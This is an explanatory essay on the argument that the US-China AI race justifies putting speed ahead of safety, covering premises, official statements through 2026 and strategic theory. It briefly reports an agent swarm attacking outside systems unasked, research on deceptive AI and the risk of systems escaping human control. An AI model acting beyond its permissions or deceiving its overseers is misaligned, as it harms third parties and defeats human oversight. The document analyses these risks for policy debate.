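# AI as a Dual-Use Strategic Technology, and the Argument That Winning Comes Before Safety

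## The argument and the terms it depends on

The strategic priority argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) matters so much in the rivalry between states that safety and ethical limits should give way to speed. Officials, company heads and strategists make it most often about the United States and China. It rests on a forecast that the first country to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could dominate the rest. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would far surpass them.

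Most defenders of the argument say that safety takes time, which a country in a close race cannot spare. Few call safety worthless. Critics reply that the race is itself a danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three ways the race could go wrong: the rival may win, the contest may lead to war, and people may lose control of the systems they build.

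### Dual-use technology

Policy texts use "dual-use" in two senses. The older one comes from export control, the licensing of goods that could strengthen a foreign military. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations) defines an item as dual-use if it has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition covers any item, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. EU controls apply mainly to listed goods such as computers, sensors and lasers, but exporters also need permission for unlisted dual-use items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*.

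In the wider sense, a dual-use technology is one that people can use for great benefit or serious harm, whether or not the military is involved. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that AI policy has no standard definition and borrows one from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. Under the order, AI was dual-use if it performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

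A foundation model, a large general model that developers can adapt to many uses, fits both senses. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, attributes this to the low cost of moving such a model from one field to another. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could sift intelligence reports. The same generality allows misuse, since a model that can find software flaws for repair can also find them for an attacker.

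Other states have trouble telling whether a model is for civilian or military use. Hickey calls the ease of telling the two apart "distinguishability", a concept from earlier work on arms control, and rates it as low for data and algorithms and somewhat better for computing power. To convert a civilian model, a military has to connect it to military hardware, test it under military conditions and fit it to existing systems. The more work this takes, the easier it is for outsiders to distinguish the two uses. Where it takes little work, a large civilian AI programme can look like preparation for war. This feeds a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure.

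### How the claim arose

The central concept, "decisive strategic advantage", is older than the present rivalry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a superiority, in technology and otherwise, that would allow an actor "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. In the debate about states, it means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including by disarming or coercing them. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require far more than the power to destroy. The nuclear powers, for example, can destroy each other but cannot dominate each other. Bostrom's term also covered an AI system that gained such an advantage for itself. Strategists later applied the term to a state instead, and assumed that the state would control the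 system.

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", which is the best-known form of the claim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. People who repeat it usually leave out the rest of what he said. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead.

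In the United States, the claim entered official advice through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* (2021), by Schmidt and Work, described AI as dual-use and fast-spreading, called China a peer in many areas, and concluded that the United States must win the AI part of its rivalry with China. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The commissioners were writing about a broad contest over technology and the economy, and did not predict that one invention would settle it.

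That prediction reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

### The case for speed

The fullest statement of the case is Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of that series. It begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition that barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligent systems working as researchers could fit a century of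 military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each year would bring ten or more years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq.

He expects such an advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage warheads, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also fears what a dictatorship would do with the same power at home. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might rebel, but a regime with an obedient robotic force would not face that risk and could last indefinitely.

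The argument is strongest on safety. Aschenbrenner accepts that people may struggle to trust and control superhuman systems, and thinks developers might have to stop for six months during the most dangerous period. Only a country well ahead could do that without losing its lead. A country two years ahead could use some of that time for safety work, while one two months ahead would have no margin.

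He thinks a treaty would not help because the reward for cheating would be too great. The arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by either side could not overturn the balance. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that secretly broke an agreement could gain total dominance.

In 2026, Harvard students debated the Trump administration's AI strategy, including the Pentagon's January memorandum. According to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team in favour gave a shorter version of the argument, that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that adopting an imperfect strategy now was better than waiting for a perfect one. Their opponents answered that winning a race is not a strategy, and that speed produces security only when institutions can govern what they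 acquire.

### What "safety" covers

An AI system can do harm by failing its operators, by serving a malicious operator well, or by serving a legitimate operator in a way that law or ethics forbids. People use the word "safety" for protection against all three, though haste affects each differently.

Accidents range from ordinary malfunctions to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Preventing accidents depends on testing and on alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Testing and improving alignment take time and computing power before release, so preventing accidents conflicts with speed more directly than reducing other risks does. Winning also protects less against accidents than against other risks, because a government that cannot control its own system gains little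 from having built it first.

Misuse means deliberate harm by criminals, terrorists or hostile states, and defenders of speed often cite it as a reason to move fast. Schmidt and Work argue that a country without widespread AI of its own cannot defend itself against attackers who have it. Aschenbrenner ranks new means of mass killing as the greatest existential risk from AGI, and wants laboratories locked down so that nobody can steal the models. That precaution protects both the lead and the public. Fast and open release puts both at risk, and the opposing Harvard team warned that models released this way can pass on practical knowledge that used to be hard to acquire, including knowledge useful for cyberattacks and weapons.

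Legal and ethical limits concern systems that work as their operators wish but mostly harm other people, for example in mass surveillance or the selection of targets. A ban on one use need not delay development, but it removes an option, and the argument's defenders fear a rival who keeps it. Some of the Harvard debaters also objected to limits set by companies, arguing that no maker of rifles or artillery has a veto over how commanders use them. That objection is about who should set the limits, so someone who accepts it can still want strict ones.

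### Six premises

The argument needs six claims to reach its conclusion:

1. Leadership in AI brings decisive power.
2. A hostile rival is close and will not stop.
3. A lead gained by haste lasts long enough to be used.
4. Safety work costs time that matters.
5. Losing is worse than the added risk.
6. The winner can contain the added risk or repair the damage later.

If leadership in AI brings useful but not decisive power, AI is one asset among many. A government might still want to lead, but the case for letting AI leadership override other aims fails. Mateusz adds a worse possibility, that both sides could race, arm themselves heavily and end in a standoff like the nuclear one, with neither able to dominate. He also cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to impose the political outcome it wanted. The Gulf War had a more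 limited aim, expelling an army from Kuwait. It shows that a technological lead can win a battle quickly, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires the lead to bring decisive power.

The argument assumes that the rival is close behind and would keep racing even if the other side stopped. If the rival is far behind, there is time for caution. An agreement is possible if the rival would stop when the other side did, and haste can then no longer be justified by saying that it will race anyway. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mateusz reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission calling for a Manhattan Project cited no evidence of such an intention. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that talk of an unavoidable contest helps to bring one about. But Aschenbrenner's claim was that China would compete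 in earnest once its leaders saw what was at stake, so evidence of restraint today weakens his forecast without refuting it.

A short-lived lead would undo a different part of the case, the idea that speed secures victory. The country would take on all of the extra risk, and its rivals would soon catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out why defenders expect a lasting lead. Once AI systems take over AI research, progress depends mainly on the quality of those systems, and the leader has the best ones, so the gap keeps growing. However, if both sides improve at the same exponential rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind, although each month contains more and more progress. For the delay to lengthen, the leader's growth rate must exceed the follower's. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer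 to others, narrows the lead, and Aschenbrenner himself expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories improved their security.

If safety work takes little time, a government can do it without giving up its lead. How much a delay matters depends on the size of that lead. Two weeks of testing could erase a ten-day lead but would barely reduce an eight-month one.

Whether losing the race would be worse than the added risk is partly a value judgement. If the added risk is worse, the race is not worth winning, even if every other premise is true. Mateusz quotes an opponent of racing who calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one crosses the finish line. Formal models can make the comparison exact, but someone still has to judge how bad defeat would be. Aschenbrenner treats defeat as close to the permanent end of political freedom.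 A Brazilian or an Indonesian, who would live under another country's dominance in either case, might see less difference between the outcomes and more reason to fear an accident.

The last premise is what allows safety to be postponed, because people can return to it later only if they can still act. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state to build superintelligence will rule. They identify the belief that operators will keep control as the point where this doctrine differs from the view that superintelligence would end human control. A government can restore a suspended regulation or withdraw a faulty model, but it cannot regain authority over a system that has escaped its control. For that kind of failure, postponing safety amounts to giving it up. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI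 systems has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about keeping control.

Defenders of the argument do not need to be certain of any of the six premises. Even a modest chance of permanent subjection could justify considerable haste, though by the same reasoning a modest chance of catastrophe could justify caution. The premises also affect one another. Very rapid self-improvement by AI systems would make a lead more decisive and perhaps more durable, but it would also leave less time to notice and correct a loss of control. The evidence that most strengthens the first half of the argument therefore tends to weaken the last part.

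### Three versions of the argument

The simplest version of the argument is that safety work should wait until the race is won. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the way officials and firms invoke national security against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Someone can oppose one style of regulation without opposing all safety work. As a general rule, though, putting off safety until the race is won requires all six premises, and depends most on the hope that problems can be repaired later. It also requires the race to have an end, since otherwise the time for safety work would never come.

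Aschenbrenner holds a more careful version, in which the leading country slows down for safety as far as its lead allows. To do this, it has to know how far ahead it is, trust that estimate and be willing to give up some of its lead. Each of these is hard when the rival works in secret and the leader is rushing because it fears defeat. Aschenbrenner concedes that a country only two months ahead would almost certainly not slow down. In a close contest, then, following his version would mean acting in nearly the same way as following the simplest one.

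The 2021 commission took a third position, that safety is part of the lead. Schmidt and Work wanted democracies to build privacy protection into AI and use it responsibly, as part of a contest over values. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) gave whole chapters to "justified confidence" in AI systems and to the risks of autonomous weapons. On this view, a commander will not rely on a system that fails without warning, and allies will not adopt one they distrust. Its supporters accept that AI brings power and that China is a serious rival, but deny that safety is mainly a delay. Their argument supports only precautions whose military or commercial benefits make up for the time and money they take. It gives no reason to run a three-month test that brings no such benefit, even if the test would prevent a catastrophe.

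## What officials and companies have said, in the United States and China

The 2021 commission treated safety as part of the American lead in AI. Since January 2025, American officials have more often treated it as a hindrance, though few reject it outright. Some of their speeches and orders set aside rules for companies, and others set aside the military's own approval procedures, for reasons ranging from economic growth to war.

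### The Paris speech and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that were originally about AI safety. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

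Vance's main target was regulation, especially in Europe. According to the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he complained that EU privacy law burdens small firms with endless compliance costs. He argued that strict rules would stifle a new industry and protect the companies already on top, and that success would go to those who built power stations and chip factories. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI for military and surveillance purposes, and promised to stop them. But he did not claim that the first country to reach some level of AI would dominate the rest. His argument was mainly economic, so it could hold even if leadership in AI brought wealth without decisive power. It also justifies less than a claim about dominance would, because faster growth is a reason to consider the cost of each rule but a poor reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.

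Near the end, Vance conceded that none of this meant "that all concerns about safety go out the window", as quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He did not say which concerns would stay or who would deal with them.

After the summit, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued instead that AI's strategic importance called for more attention to safety. It expected AI systems to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, so it wanted the next summit to address the democracies' lead, the risks of AI and the coming economic changes together.

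The strategic reason became prominent in July 2025 with the administration's AI Action Plan, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025). Trump's foreword calls it "a national security imperative" to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", because competitors are racing to exploit technologies that could "reshape the global balance of power". Trump had ordered the plan in January, after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, whose requirements he called "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The plan likewise gives up binding rules for companies, but it keeps much of the research that such rules would draw on. It supports research into how models work internally and how to keep them under control, as well as government testing of the most advanced models for security risks.

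In December 2025, Trump applied the same reasoning to state regulation. He wrote that the country needed "only One Rulebook" because its lead would not last long if companies had to seek approval from every state, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. The National Security Strategy that the White House released that month makes spreading American technology and standards, including in AI, a goal of foreign policy.

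By 2026 Trump was applying the argument to small towns that opposed data centres. He wrote that "China could not be happier" with the opposition, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that the opposition is largely about farmland, water and electricity bills. Those objections have nothing to do with the safety of AI systems, but the argument about rivalry with China can be used against any delay, including one over a water permit.

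### What the companies asked for

Companies had made similar arguments before the plan appeared, when they answered a White House call for proposals in March 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes several of the replies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Anthropic supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and pointed to China's work on powerful dual-use systems.

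The companies described much the same danger but asked for different things. OpenAI argued that state laws could hinder the economy and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general models. Anthropic asked the government to remove procedural barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that developers might have to move abroad if the United States could not meet their energy needs. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly and to share classified intelligence about threats.

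These positions leave room for some safety work. A single federal law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, and a government that can assess models quickly is more likely to find dangerous ones. But OpenAI's proposed partnership was voluntary. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A compulsory test that delayed a release would not meet that standard, even if the test was useful.

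### The Pentagon's January memorandum

In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, ordered its leaders and commanders to build an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The administration uses that name for the Department of Defense. Military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", he wrote, "and therefore speed wins".

The department's chief AI office must arrange with suppliers to deliver the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat delivery on that schedule as a primary criterion when they choose a model. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements that do not come from a statute. Many of the department's safeguards, including its directive on autonomy in weapons, are its own rules, and the memorandum exempts none of them from the board's power.

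Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He listed testing, evaluation and certification alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. He required monthly reports covering how fast the main projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take, but he ordered no count of errors or accidents. A project leader who skips a test will therefore look better in the reports, unless the system later fails badly enough to harm a mission.

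Hegseth stated his priorities most plainly in the memorandum when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". If he meant it as AI researchers do, he accepted that soldiers would use systems that may not do what people want.

In large organisations, the word also commonly means agreement between offices and plans. Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" that way elsewhere in the memorandum, as when he tells the AI office to bring existing policy into line with his directives. The disputed sentence is in a passage about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, where a warning against waiting for every office to agree would fit well. But the next paragraph is about AI models, and in that context the word usually has its technical meaning.

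The wording slightly favours reading "alignment" in the organisational sense. Whichever sense he meant, the 30-day target, the waivers and the listing of tests among possible obstacles all put speed ahead of checking.

Hegseth wrote that the department "must accept" the fifth premise of the strategic priority argument, that losing is worse than the added risk, but he gave no estimate of either risk. He also expects the race to last for the foreseeable future, so the department has no later date at which to catch up on its tests.

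He also demanded contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, a condition Anthropic later disputed. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

### The June 2026 directives

Trump took a more careful line in a June directive for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with security roles. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives its date as 5 June. Early that month, Trump also signed an executive order on AI innovation, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which the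 White House lists among his measures to keep the United States in the lead.

In NSPM-11, Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to security staff "without delay".

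He also requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each word. "Steerable" means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct the system as needed. Agencies must prioritize research on these qualities, and the department had 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. Read literally, NSPM-11 makes control a condition of use, which would rule out the trade-off that Hegseth's sentence permits if read technically.

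The timetable fits that reading less well. Agencies had 120 days both to change their purchasing to get new models quickly and to submit common methods for testing them. Models could therefore enter service before the new methods existed.

The intelligence and defence agencies also had 120 days to form partnerships with companies to protect American models, including against malicious distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The order suggests that officials doubt the lead will last unless they guard it. This precaution also does little to slow the country down.

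Critics gave more weight to the orders about speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. How agencies carry out the orders will determine which of the two priorities prevails. Some of the instructions are in a classified annex, so outsiders can check only part of the result.

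### The September 2026 slowdown debate

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On 12 September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

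He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn how things go wrong by studying current models. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other does. Companies could keep training models throughout, but would have to take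 enough time to make them safe.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He did not ask the United States to give up its lead. Anthropic makes the same case in two scenarios for 2028, saying that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's, in which the leading country uses part of its lead to work on safety. Amodei would also hold the rival back, to give the leader more time for that work.

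Trump replied the next day, during a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Superville and Tang report that he said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could set guardrails, but named none, and said that winning would help to address the risks. He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". But Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, had publicly agreed with Amodei.

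Both Trump and Amodei want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how serious the danger is and whether the country would lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump. The title's objection is strong if one country slows down alone and its rival can speed up. Amodei's answer is the chip controls, so the strength of his plan depends largely on how well they work.

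The goal that Trump and Amodei share also needs defending. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would consist of, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard put these questions to Amodei, but they are harder to answer for Trump, who said "whoever wins AI wins" without saying what the winner would gain. Bauschard also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

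China's commerce ministry also objected to the essay, according to Stan. The objection exposes a weakness in the plan, whose last step needs Chinese cooperation even though its chip controls are meant to keep China behind. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a slowdown as a way to make the American lead permanent.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

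The text calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
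3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the repairs happen.

The Accord does not limit the pace of development or create a legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, although the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

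The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. If the auditors adopt those standards, they will judge the companies by rules the companies wrote.

The Accord shows that the administration has not postponed all safety work until the race is over. Within weeks of saying that whoever wins AI wins, Trump asked companies to accept outside checks. But he did not take up Amodei's main point, that safety work needs more time than companies allow when they race.

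### Chinese statements

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between states, and sometimes warn of its dangers in the same speech. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI was "a strategic technology". He called for China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him. Two months earlier, the computer scientist Wen Gao wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". At the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", and urged states not to use AI to seek military hegemony.

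China's regulators eased their draft rules for generative AI in July 2023. They dropped a requirement that every service get a licence before release, and a standard for accurate output that developers could not realistically have met. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over foreign competitors.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri takes the change as a sign that Beijing, too, is giving up regulation for the sake of the race, and writes that party leaders "pare back any restraint that might slow deployment". His evidence supports a weaker claim, because developers still had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". These duties are compulsory, unlike the voluntary American Accord. But the rules about socialist values protect the party's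 control of information, so they are poor evidence of caution about losing control of AI or about biological weapons.

In August 2020 China added AI technologies such as speech synthesis and personalised recommendation to its list of controlled exports. The Trump administration was then pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app's American business. Because TikTok relies on recommendation algorithms, the new rule gave Beijing a say in any sale. The change suggests that Chinese officials already thought the country had AI technology worth protecting.

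In November 2023, China joined the United States, Britain and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit. The declaration warns that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and lists problems of control among the possible causes. China's signature weakens the claim that Beijing sees no shared danger and would therefore refuse to discuss one, although the declaration is not binding and China could sign it while still racing to develop AI.

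### Whether the race began as a Western fiction

Chinese leaders were competing for leadership in AI well before the American debate about AGI reached Congress. In July 2017, two months before Putin's remark and almost four years before the American commission's final report, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2018 Xi ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. These dates are evidence against the broadest form of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), that the story of an AI race between the United States and China began largely as a Western fiction.

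The idea that one country could win the AI race outright and then dominate the others came mainly from Western writers. Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission of 2024 wrote about a race to AGI, which Aschenbrenner said would give the winner dominance. Xi and the other Chinese officials spoke of chips, software, self-reliance and military power. The title of the official account of Xi's April 2025 speech includes the phrase "strongly oriented toward applications". A government that wants AI in its factories and armed forces is also competing, but no single invention would end that competition.

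The claim that the United States and China are in a race may have become truer as governments acted on it. The United States restricted chip exports to China from 2022, and in 2023 Zhang complained that a certain country was "maliciously" obstructing the technological development of others. Xi later called for China to master high-end chips. American officials can cite this drive for self-reliance as evidence of a race, although American export controls gave China a strong reason to pursue it.

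Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the origin of the story, an official in 2026 has to deal with the competition that now exists. The public statements also don't show what China is doing in secret. Abiri notes that policy debates in Beijing are closed, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and successive changes to the rules. Those sources might show no sign of a secret programme to build superintelligence.

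### Whom the argument serves

Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe the view that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Its supporters hope to "win first, tidy up later", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts it. The view assumes that speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that a country with fewer rules is safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and argues that the view is popular because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

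One of Abiri's examples has little to do with AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing described American technology companies as a key asset for the country and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook, then under threat of an antitrust case, was using the same argument that AI companies now use against state laws. Abiri also points to Google, which promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons. In early 2025 it quietly dropped the promise and said that democracies should lead the global competition.

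Supporters of speed make the same charge against their critics. In Paris, Vance told governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests a safety rule. The Decoder reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using regulation to harm smaller competitors. Anthropic had supported a California law that requires more transparency from AI companies. Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic in some ways, since chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals and common limits would restrict its American ones.

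A claim can be true even when the speaker benefits from it. China may be close behind even if the company saying so profits from light regulation, and the same applies to a company that profits from strict regulation and says models are hard to control. The speaker's interest matters most when the public cannot check the claim, such as one about what an unreleased model can do.

Statements deserve more trust when they put the speaker at a disadvantage. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators before its competitors had to is a fairly good example. The warning in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is a weaker example. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, and Basu notes that the same prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

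Speeches and submissions are good evidence of how people use the strategic priority argument, and orders are good evidence of what a government intends, but none of them can establish that the argument is true. Hegseth's 30-day target shows that he wants soldiers to have the newest models quickly. It is not evidence that an army with six-month-old models would lose to one with newer ones. Agreement among so many officials and companies does not establish the argument either, because they may all be relying on the same forecast. Whether a lead in AI would bring decisive power depends on how states fight, deter and coerce one another.

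## What strategic theory says about decisive power

A lead in AI makes a state dominant only if it gives that state a means of fighting or coercion that rivals can neither match nor deter. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for this. Military capability must jump very quickly, because a slow gain would give rivals time to copy or stop it. The new capability must also defeat nuclear deterrence, since few governments would attack a country that could still destroy some of their cities.

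In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that AI will cross a single decisive threshold. They picture progress as a series of numbered capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15, even though no single step between them would be enough to give it dominance. If so, being far ahead would matter more than being first, and a rival a few levels behind would be fairly safe.

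AI capability could become power over other states by at least six routes, and each depends on something besides a good model.

### Cyber operations

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown software flaws across every major operating system and browser. The model linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Defenders have to find and patch every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the months after the disclosure to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

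To gain power over a state this way, an attacker must reach the systems the state depends on and do lasting damage before the victim can repair them. That has been hard so far. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work but only about four of some thirty attempted break-ins succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks in wartime.

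This evidence predates Mythos, so it is a weak guide to what such a model could do. Time is a firmer limit on how a government could use it. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and six months have already passed. A government that wanted to exploit the advantage would have had to attack before others caught up, and the country it attacked would still have had its other weapons.

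### Finding and disabling nuclear forces

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, describes how AI could threaten nuclear deterrence but does not predict that it will. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

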